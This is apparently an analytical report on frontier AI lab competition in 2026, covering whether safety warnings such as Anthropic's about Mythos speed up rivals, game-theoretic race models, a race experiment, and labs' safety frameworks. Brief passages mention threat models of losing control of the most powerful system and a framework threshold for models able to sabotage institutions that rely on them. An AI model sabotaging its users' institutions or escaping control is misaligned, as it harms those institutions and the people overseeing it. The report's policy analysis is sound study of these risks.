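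The lack of a patch explains why a head start for selected defenders would have achieved little in biology, but not why the labs were willing to sell the models at all. It can also be a reason for more caution, since society would have no quick repair if the safeguards failed. To sell the models, the labs had to trust their filters, which was easier in biology in 2025 than it later was in hacking. Hardly any customer has an honest reason to ask for help with the steps that lead to a weapon, so a lab could block a narrow group of requests and annoy few people, whereas security staff ask for exploits every day. The evidence of danger was also weaker in biology, where Anthropic and OpenAI were acting on a possibility they could not exclude. In hacking, Mythos had already produced working attacks.

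Anthropic's actions a year later support this reading. When it launched Fable 5, it said it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of biological requests was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and its models had become better at laboratory science. In one test, they predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and did better than specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help design gene therapies or dangerous viruses. Security tools had already posed this problem, and Anthropic responded in much the same way. It diverted most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, and planned to let a small number of approved researchers use Fable 5 without that restriction.

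## Can a safety warning speed up a rival?

Anthropic published its warning about Mythos so that defenders could prepare, but OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developers could read it too. A competitor that learns of a dangerous model can guess that the model's developer is ahead, and may decide to work faster. If that happens often enough, even honest warnings could do more harm than saying nothing.

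In November 2026 Haotian Ding, of Renmin University of China, published a mathematical model of this problem in which two labs each make one decision. One lab has verified evidence of danger and either warns the public or stays silent. If it warns, defenders act, for instance by patching software. Its competitor then either keeps to its schedule or accelerates, for example by starting a training run early.

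### What the rival infers

Lab A knows whether its tests have found a dangerous capability and whether it has reached an important technical milestone. Its competitor, lab B, knows neither. Labs that have reached the milestone ("advanced" labs) find dangerous capabilities more often than other labs do, so finding one is evidence, but not proof, that a lab is advanced.

The values in this table are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

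| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that A's tests find a danger | 0.2 |
| q | Probability that A is advanced if they do | 0.6 |
| q0 | Probability that A is advanced if they don't | 0.2 |
| vL, vH | B's gain from accelerating if A is not advanced (vL) or is (vH) | 1 and 3 |
| c | B's ordinary cost of accelerating | 1.5 |
| h | B's extra expected cost of rushing when the danger is real | 0.5 |
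| b | A's gain from warning, including any outside reward | 4, then 6 |
| k | A's cost of checking and preparing a warning | Anything from 0 to C = 16, all equally likely |
| KL, KH | A's loss if B accelerates, when A is not advanced (KL) or is (KH) | 2 and 4 |

B gains more by accelerating when A is advanced because it might otherwise lose a market that it could still win.

Before any warning, B thinks there is a 28% chance that A is advanced. It expects accelerating to bring in 1.56 and cost 1.6, so it keeps to its schedule. A warning confirms the danger, which raises the cost to 2. But it also makes B think A is more likely to be advanced. If B now puts that probability at m, it expects to gain 1 + 2m, which covers the cost only if m is at least 0.5. In general, the threshold is

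u = (c + h − vL)/(vH − vL).

If a regulator published every dangerous finding, B would put the probability at q = 0.6 and would always accelerate. When A can choose whether to publish, B also has to consider which labs would have stayed silent.

### Why advanced labs stay silent more often

Suppose B accelerates after a warning with probability x. By warning, A gains b, loses k and expects to lose another Kx, where K is KH or KL. So A warns only if k is at most b − Kx, which happens with probability (b − Kx)/C. An advanced lab loses more if B accelerates, because it has a lead to protect, so it warns less often than other labs given the same evidence of danger.

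B takes this into account, so its belief after a warning is

m = q(b − KHx) / [q(b − KHx) + (1 − q)(b − KLx)].

With b at 4, B cannot settle on one response. If it never accelerated, both kinds of lab would warn equally often, so B would put the chance that a warning came from an advanced lab at 0.6 and would want to accelerate. If it always accelerated, an advanced lab would gain nothing overall by warning and would keep quiet. All warnings would then come from labs without a lead, so B would have no reason to accelerate.

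The stable outcome lies in between, where B accelerates just often enough for its belief after a warning to equal u. Putting the example's numbers into the formula for m and setting it to 0.5 gives 0.3(b − 4x) = 0.2(b − 2x), so x = b/8. The general solution is

x = b/b†, where b† = KH + (1 − q)u(KH − KL)/(q − u).

In the example, b† is 8, so B always accelerates after a warning if b is 8 or more. If q is no higher than u, B never accelerates after a warning, because dangerous findings are too weakly linked to progress.

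Companies don't make such decisions at random, but the probability can also represent A's uncertainty about B. Ding analyzes a version in which only B knows its cost of accelerating, so A cannot tell how B will respond. The main results change little.

If the gain from warning is small (no more than KL), there is also an outcome in which no lab ever warns, because each expects B to treat any warning as a sign of a lead. Ding argues that this silence is unstable. Labs without a lead would gain the most by breaking it, so B should assume that an unexpected warning came from one of them.

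### Rewarding labs for warnings

A government that wanted more warnings might pay for them or offer legal protection to labs that report. In the example, either could raise b from 4 to 6.

| | b = 4 | b = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advanced labs with a dangerous finding that warn | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| Share of other labs with a dangerous finding that warn | 18.75% | 28.1% |
| Warnings per dangerous finding | 0.15 | 0.225 |
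| B's belief after a warning that A is advanced | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that B accelerates after a warning | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Accelerations per dangerous finding | 0.075 | 0.169 |

The number of warnings rises by half, but the number of accelerations more than doubles. The larger reward persuades more of the advanced labs to speak, which would push B's belief above 0.5 if nothing else changed. B responds by accelerating more often, which deters enough of those labs to bring B's belief back to 0.5. An official who checked the published warnings would find them as accurate as before and from the same mix of labs, and could easily miss that the race had intensified.

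The value of exactly 0.5 depends on B having a single threshold. If rivals' private costs differ, their belief rises a little with the reward, but less than it would if they did not respond. The low reporting rates result from the choice of C and are not an estimate of how many dangers labs conceal.

### When a warning still lowers the risk

Suppose the defenders' response to a warning lowers the probability of a serious accident by σ. Suppose also that the warning has probability x of speeding up a rival, which would raise the probability of a serious accident by d. On average, the warning makes the world safer if dx is less than σ.

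In Ding's numerical example, σ is three percentage points and d is four, so a warning lowers the risk as long as B accelerates less than 75% of the time. In the worked example above, each warning lowers the risk by one point on average when b is 4, but doesn't lower it when b is 6. The best value of b is 3, so a modest reward can help, but one that is too large can cancel the benefit.

In the model, voluntary warnings must lower the risk if A receives no outside reward and warns only because it would itself suffer in an accident. Warning costs A money and may shrink its lead, so A would warn only if it expected the defenders' work to reduce the risk by more than B's acceleration increased it. A's decision to warn is therefore evidence that the warning helps.

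This argument fails if a warning brings a lab customers or investors, because the lab may then issue it even when doing so raises the risk. Altman's charge of "fear-based marketing" is therefore relevant even if Anthropic's claims about Mythos were true. The argument also fails if a warning mainly protects the lab's own users while the race endangers everyone else.

And A has to predict correctly how the defenders will respond, which is difficult. If Anthropic expected maintainers to patch flaws faster than they did, it also overestimated σ.

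### Telling only the defenders

A lab could instead report the danger privately to those who can fix it. If labs could report only this way and the reports never leaked, B would learn nothing and would keep to its schedule. If private reports also brought the same gain as public ones, both kinds of lab in the example would report a quarter of their dangerous findings.

In practice a private report reaches fewer defenders, so suppose it is worth 3.6 to A, compared with 4 for a public warning, and A can choose either. Labs without a lead all report in public. Advanced labs split, and about 30% of those that report do so privately. They can't all report privately, because B would then ignore public warnings and the advanced labs would have no reason to avoid them. The probability that B accelerates after a public warning falls from 50% to 10%, while the share of dangerous findings that A reports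 through either channel rises from 15% to 23%.

In Ding's example, adding a slightly less effective private channel cuts the probability of acceleration from 61% to 8%. Reporting then reduces the accident risk by 0.16 percentage points instead of 0.02. If the government pays the same reward for either kind of report, raising the reward no longer makes B more likely to accelerate, because it doesn't change how much A prefers going public to reporting privately.

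Secrecy can have a drawback that Ding's single-round model leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. When the firms can hide their capabilities, it is harder for them to sustain a deliberate slowdown that gives safety work time to keep up. A private channel might therefore prevent one burst of acceleration but make a lasting slowdown less likely.

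### More than one rival, and more than a warning

*China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow, 2026) described Chinese developers trying to close the gap after Anthropic said that Mythos was edging towards recursive self-improvement. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported private fears in China about a powerful American model that the country could not access.

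Ding does not analyse several rivals acting at once, and the effect of having more of them isn't obvious. With more rivals, it is more likely that at least one will hurry. But each has less to gain if others hurry too, and a lab that expects several rivals to pursue the capability will warn less often. A private channel would also be harder to keep secret from rivals, since some of them, such as Google, are defenders themselves.

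Ding's model also assumes that a warning confirms only the danger. But after the leak in March, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that Mythos was "the most capable we've built to date", and Anthropic later published test scores along with its warning. Competitors therefore had little need to infer progress from the warning. Ding acknowledges this and deliberately leaves out direct reports of capability to see whether a warning could provoke pursuit without them.

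This probably makes the model's account of selective silence less relevant to Mythos, because Anthropic did not hide its lead. It also suggests that a lab could take a less drastic step than secrecy by telling the public which software needs urgent repair without publishing how far its model outscored rivals' models, though sceptics would then have even less to check.

### When a lead discourages rivals

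Ding assumes that B can still catch up. If A's lead were too large to overcome, B would gain less by chasing an advanced lab than a slower one (vH would be below vL). News of progress would then discourage B, and advanced labs would have more reason than slower ones to speak.

*Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models a similar race, in which two firms each need two breakthroughs to win a patent and choose at every moment how hard to work. A firm's effort is proportional to what it would gain from its next breakthrough. When one firm has made its first breakthrough, a rival that has made none works less hard because it will probably lose, while a rival that has also made its first works harder because either could win.

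A firm that can prove its progress has to guess where its rival stands. Kocourek finds that such a firm announces a breakthrough at once only if the research is difficult, because its rival will then probably stay behind for a long time. If the research is easy, the firm stays silent. If the difficulty is moderate, each firm would like the other to announce first.

Gill (2008) describes another way to deter a rival. A leader can publish intermediate results to show that it is committed to the project, which may persuade the rival to give up even though the results also help that rival.

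The same news can encourage a rival by showing that a problem is easier than it looked. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) attributes this idea to a model by Choi, in which nobody knows at first how likely the first stage of research is to succeed, so one firm's success raises everyone's estimate. This could matter a great deal in AI, where a lab may not know whether a line of research is worth a billion dollars until somebody else has made it work.

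Some evidence from the drug industry suggests that disclosure can deter competitors. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* found that when a strong competitor announced the start of an early clinical trial, companies invested less in the same area of medicine, but they invested more when the competitor was weak. If AI labs behaved the same way, a warning from a leading lab would slow its rivals down. But drug development takes many years and ends in a patent that can shut competitors out, so a strong early lead is worth more than it is in AI, where a model can lose its lead within months.

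In April 2026, OpenAI could contest Anthropic's lead. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in early May that the head start promised to defenders was "disappearing faster than expected". Both Ding's and Kocourek's models therefore suggest that news of Mythos would have encouraged rather than discouraged OpenAI.

### Did the Mythos warning speed up OpenAI?

OpenAI had finished the longest part of training GPT-5.5 before the warning. In late March, Altman told staff that the company had completed initial development of the model, then codenamed Spud, according to The Information. *OpenAI Raises $122 Billion, Kills Sora and Reveals a Model Called Spud* (Law, 2026) gives the date as 24 March, two days before the leak about Mythos and two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*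 quotes Altman as expecting the model in "a few weeks". OpenAI released it 30 days later, roughly as he had predicted.

OpenAI was already hurrying. In March, it decided to close its video app, Sora, to free computing power for Spud and other work. The Information reported that employees had complained about the app's use of computing power as competition with Anthropic and Google grew.

It isn't clear when OpenAI first heard about Mythos. Anthropic had warned American officials by about 10 March and had customers testing the model by the time of the leak, so competitors may have heard about it before then. But even a rumour in early March would have come too late to explain a model that finished its main training on 24 March.

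The warning could still have affected the launch date. "A few weeks" is vague enough that OpenAI might have moved GPT-5.5 forward from early May. But the model came six weeks after GPT-5.4, a pace that Fortune (2026) linked to fierce competition for business customers. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that Anthropic had launched its latest model a week before. OpenAI would have felt both pressures without any warning about hacking.

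GPT-5.4-Cyber, the more permissive model for vetted defenders, looks more like a reaction. OpenAI announced it one week after Mythos, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Cyber Model to Limited Group in Race With Mythos* (2026) presented it as a reaction. But OpenAI did not mention Mythos in its announcement, and described the model as preparation for its own more capable models over the next few months. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, a source had told Axios that OpenAI was already finalising a security product for selected partners. Axios first reported that OpenAI would stagger the release of its new model, then corrected the story to say the product was separate from Spud.

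Even if OpenAI did rush out GPT-5.4-Cyber, this isn't the kind of acceleration that is dangerous in Ding's model. Ding warns against confusing a push for greater capability with giving defenders wider access, which may lower the risk of an accident.

Judging by the available dates, the warning cannot have caused OpenAI to build GPT-5.5, and it probably moved the launch by a couple of weeks at most. The best evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the warning would be an internal launch schedule from before 26 March, but OpenAI has not published one. The warning may have had more influence on work that started later, such as GLM-5.3, though Z.ai's public challenge to Anthropic's policy does not establish when or why Z.ai began that work.

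### A rumour about mathematics

OpenAI's response is much better documented in a case from September that concerned a mathematical problem rather than a safety warning. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, is whether a smooth flow under these equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time.

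According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. That day, it set teams of AI agents to work on all the Millennium problems that were still open and on some easier problems. When about 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group with about 10,000 agents running at once proved that smooth solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down.

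The rumour was partly wrong. OpenAI later traced it to Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a version of the fluid problem with no viscosity and an outside force, which is not a Millennium problem. OpenAI learned this only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement.

OpenAI said it started because of the rumours and a sudden improvement in an internal model that it had been training since 28 August. It might have tried the problems eventually without the rumours, but the rumours help explain why it started that day. In a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as writing that OpenAI eventually agreed it had sent its first prompt after hearing about the pair's work.

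The two sides disagreed about whether OpenAI had benefited from that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, and Buckmaster wrote that he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained the model on them. OpenAI said neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it became public. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that the company denied all the allegations.

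This episode shows that a lab can redirect enormous resources within a day because of a rumour. A lab would probably respond less readily to a safety warning. OpenAI could use a model it already had, which is much easier than bringing forward a training run, and the rumour did not confirm any danger that might have made it hesitate. In the worked example, setting h to zero halves the threshold u from 0.5 to 0.25, so B needs much less evidence of a lead before it accelerates.

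The episode also suggests that a private warning to defenders would be hard to keep secret. Two mathematicians working on their own could not hide their progress from a competitor until they were ready to publish. A confidential warning about a model like Mythos would have to go to dozens of companies, and at least one of them might be building a similar model.

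## Do labs that fall behind take more risks?

People who worry about an AI race usually fear that a lab will skip tests and safeguards to save time when it learns it is behind, though it could work harder instead. In the best-known model of the problem, the lab that is behind does skip safeguards, but the danger comes from how the leader reacts to a close competitor.

### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

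*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

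Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. So the laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

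s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%. If the lead halves to 0.1, safety halves to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%. A leader that is at least 0.5 ahead can choose complete safety.

The laggard is even more careless, with half the leader's safety level in both examples. But it loses the race, and in the model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. That assumption suits a race to a single decisive invention but not the hacking models of 2026, because attackers could download GLM-5.3 whether or not Z.ai was in the lead.

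### Knowing where rivals stand

Better information can make this race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have e at 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a 42% risk if each knows both.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a careless team wins only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, which can happen as easily with two strong teams as with two weak ones. Public capabilities therefore tend to create more risk, but this can reverse when there is less at stake between the teams. For example, with e at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only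 its own.

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a similar race between two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and a 73% chance if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the one by Armstrong and colleagues.

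Luck affects whether a race becomes more dangerous when states know each other's capabilities. They may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and cut back on safety. In the main numerical example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m, which is higher when luck matters less, is above about 6. When luck matters more, a small lead isn't worth much extra risk, so it helps more to reveal who is far behind.

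The arms race of the 1950s shows how a state can react when it wrongly believes it is far behind. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping that the United States would give up. American officials, who could not tell how many missiles the Soviets really had, built their own faster instead. When they discovered their mistake in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

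Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. Risk then rises, because each state benefits less from its own precautions and the weaker competitor's carelessness adds to the danger. This version fits AI labs better, since several of them have dangerous models in use at once.

A small lead in hacking has not been very decisive so far, since OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks and customers could switch. If that continues, the model supports openness about what each lab's AI can do. A lead in automating AI research might be much more decisive, because the leader could use its AI to extend the lead. Publishing the labs' exact positions in the race could then be dangerous, even if rivals inferred nothing from a safety warning.

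### An experiment with an imaginary race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 paid participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps. Each round also paid a small amount:

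| Own choice | If the rival chose Safe | If the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize. But a winner, and only a winner, could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the winner's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

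From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The rate was 64% in the 10% group and 56% in each of the others. The researchers had predicted that a maximum of 90% would make people more careful than one of 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. A rival's last move had the clearest association with a player's next one. In the most detailed version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The odds were also about a third higher for each step further behind a player was (coefficient −0.296 per step of lead, p = 0.048). If a player would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time,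 a rival's Unsafe move would raise that to about 65%, and being one step further behind would raise it to about 57%.

The evidence about falling behind is weak. The paper plots how often laggards chose Unsafe but doesn't give a single percentage, and the coefficient applies only after both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern reverses, and leaders are slightly more likely than laggards to choose Unsafe again. The coefficient also stops being statistically significant (p = 0.113) when the analysis leaves out players' first choices. Leaders and laggards are also difficult to compare because Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so people who like taking risks tend to become leaders.

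The evidence that people copy a rival's risky move is stronger, though not conclusive. The analysis planned in advance, which used a different statistical method, found a smaller effect that narrowly missed significance. If labs behave at all like the participants, seeing a rival take a shortcut may lower a lab's standards more than falling behind does.

Participants may also have found the game hard to judge. In the 90% group, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect to keep about 7 units each, while two who always chose Safe could expect 59. Some risk made sense because a single Unsafe move was often enough to win, but it is hard to explain why people took that risk more than half the time. With only £2 at stake, many may not have worked out the expected payoffs.

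### A prize for one and a danger for all

The setback in that experiment hurt only the winner. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan models three labs, where a catastrophe at any one could ruin them all. Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

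Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a month's delay can lower the total danger. Gan calls this reduction V, the value of a month. A lab racing against N − 1 others accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. The discount rate counts N times because each lab bears only one Nth of the danger that its own speed creates. If the labs chose a common speed to maximise their total gain, they would accept the delay whenever V was at least r. With Gan's numbers, racing labs require a month to cut the danger by 8.3 percentage points on the model's scale of cumulative hazard, while coordinated labs require only 0.25.

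The table shows the resulting probability of catastrophe.

| Computing power each lab spends on safety | Labs race | Labs coordinate their speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Requiring more safety research helps less than one might expect, because the labs in the model respond by raising the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. This leaves no computing power for customers. No real lab could do that for long, but the model leaves out income from customers, so its labs lose nothing by it.

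The 75.0% is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18-month race, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set κ so that the labs would choose the speed in that scenario. When Gan starts from 25% instead, coordination still lowers the risk, to 3.8%.

Coordination keeps the risk low only if the labs are extremely patient. When 5% of computing power goes to safety, the coordinated labs use only 0.06% for capability research and take 69 months to finish. If they could delay by at most a year, the risk would be 47%. The benefit also depends on safety research making steady progress while the labs wait. Without that progress, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous models, and the labs would have no reason to slow down.

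If one lab alone slows to the coordinated speed, the other two cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. The drop in risk is about a quarter of what it would be if all three labs slowed to that speed.

### When caution is in a lab's own interest

A purely selfish company may also want to slow down, because a disaster would end its profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that ignore any harm to others and can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk losing all their future profits.

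Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. Slowing to the pace of safety research would then cut profit growth to 5%. Both firms would gain by holding back together if racing carried a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 5% a year, but they might still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

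Even in the cautious outcome, a firm that is behind develops AI at full speed. If risk depends only on the most advanced AI in existence, this adds no danger until the firm catches up. The leader can pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. This argument makes sense if the danger is losing control of the most powerful system, but it is less convincing for hacking, where a second capable model with poor safeguards gives attackers another option.

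Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion about two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. If that harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is smaller and the states are nearly level, both race. In some intermediate cases, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance to overtake. This is the clearest case in which falling behind itself leads a competitor to take more risk.

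But a laggard may also give up or wait. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if a laggard is not very capable, or the rivalry is only moderate, it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Courts could give companies another reason for caution. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster harms every team equally, so the team that caused it faces no extra penalty. Suppose that team also had to pay damages worth 0.2, a fifth of the value of winning. With e at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, overtaking would become less attractive to the laggard, and the leader could raise its safety from 0.4 to about 0.63 without losing the race. Liability would be a weaker deterrent if a catastrophe were so large that the company could not pay, or if the victims of a cyberattack never learned which model the attacker used.

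The influence of customers and reputation is harder to assess. A bank may avoid a supplier whose model has caused a scandal, and Anthropic hopes that competition for trust can produce what it calls a "race to the top". But customers also dislike safeguards that get in their way, as OpenAI learned when security teams complained about refusals. The effect isn't clear from revenue either. Anthropic's and OpenAI's annual revenue rates both nearly tripled between Platformer's figures from earlier in 2026 and Parekh's from November, even though the two companies set different terms of access. Anthropic's restriction may have been too brief to affect these totals.

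Labs could also make losing a race less bad for the loser. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) considers a pledge by every competitor to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. The winner then keeps less, and a rival's victory is easier to accept. If the labs in the earlier example pledged half their profits, and thought the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.31 and the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.64. Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining, especially when the race is most dangerous, provided that everyone joins and keeps the pledge.

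### From games to real labs

The participants in the experiment spent a few minutes on a decision worth a couple of pounds, and they could see exactly how far ahead their rival was. A frontier lab has executives, safety staff, investors and lawyers, and it can only estimate what its rivals have built. The experiment is therefore some evidence that people copy risky behaviour when they compete, but we can't use it to estimate how often a lab would skip a safety test. Using language models as players wouldn't solve this problem, because *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put leading models into the same race and found that they followed more extreme policies than people did.

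The mathematical models are most useful for identifying which factors matter, such as how close the competitors are, how much the loser loses, and whether a lab in second place can cause harm. Their percentages are much less reliable, because nobody has measured quantities like e or κ for a real company. Two models can also disagree simply because one assumes that a small lead is enough to win.

Events in 2026 only partly fit the theoretical models. Z.ai and Moonshot were behind and published their models' weights, while Anthropic was ahead and restricted access. But publishing weights was already common among Chinese developers, so the two labs may have done so for reasons other than being behind. Both also became somewhat more careful as they caught up. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, and Moonshot said it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Armstrong and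 colleagues predict that a leader with a vanishing lead will cut safety most, but Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for almost seven weeks after OpenAI had caught up.

A lab usually catches up by building a more dangerous model, so it has more reason for caution just as its competitive position changes. Separating the two effects would require comparing how a lab treats equally dangerous models when it is ahead and when it is behind. The closest example is OpenAI, which withheld GPT-2 when it led the field and sold GPT-5.5 when it was the second lab to reach that model's level of hacking ability. But OpenAI had become a much larger business in the seven years between those decisions, and the two models posed very different dangers.

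## What do the labs' safety frameworks say about rivals?

A lab's safety framework can include a competitor clause, which lets the lab change its requirements because of what other developers do. OpenAI announced one in April 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos, because it was no longer willing to promise restraint that other labs might not match.

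### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crossing a threshold requires | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development too | Protections that Anthropic sets for itself, and a published analysis of the risk | A documented safety case before broad release |
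| Internal use | Covered at "Critical", and at "High" for large-scale use of models that can hack | Covered in risk reports if a model adds significant new risk | Covered for large-scale use of models that could advance AI research |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and a trust | An internal governance body |
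| Allowance for rivals | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, on four conditions | Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | Security measures bring their full benefit only if other labs adopt them |

OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" if it could significantly increase existing dangers of severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create a new kind of danger. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2025 OpenAI had not decided which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model, so it promised to halt further development until it had. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published soon afterwards, criticized the framework for leaving this undecided and for not requiring a specific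 level of assurance, and concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

The gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its forthcoming model Astra might warrant a Critical rating for hacking. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was replacing the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given any model that rating. *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 framework, which appears to be the latest OpenAI has published.

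Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July. It sets four thresholds for a model: helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons, helping well-funded teams to make new ones, being in a position to sabotage the institutions that rely on it, and automating research. None of them concerns hacking, and Anthropic has not logged removing a hacking threshold since February. Anthropic therefore seems to have restricted Mythos even though these thresholds did not require it.

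For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry. The two lists can differ a great deal. For new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends protections strong enough that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal a model or reliably get past its safeguards. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

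Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April, ten days after the Mythos announcement, and still listed it as the latest version in July. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, explains that the company added lower warning levels, which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level. The company also raised its security standard for models that people could misuse. The previous version had already extended some rules to large-scale internal use, according to a passage quoted by AI for Less Suffering.

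According to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures depend on others for their full effect. Someone might cite this as a reason for a competitor clause, but it does not give DeepMind permission to relax anything.

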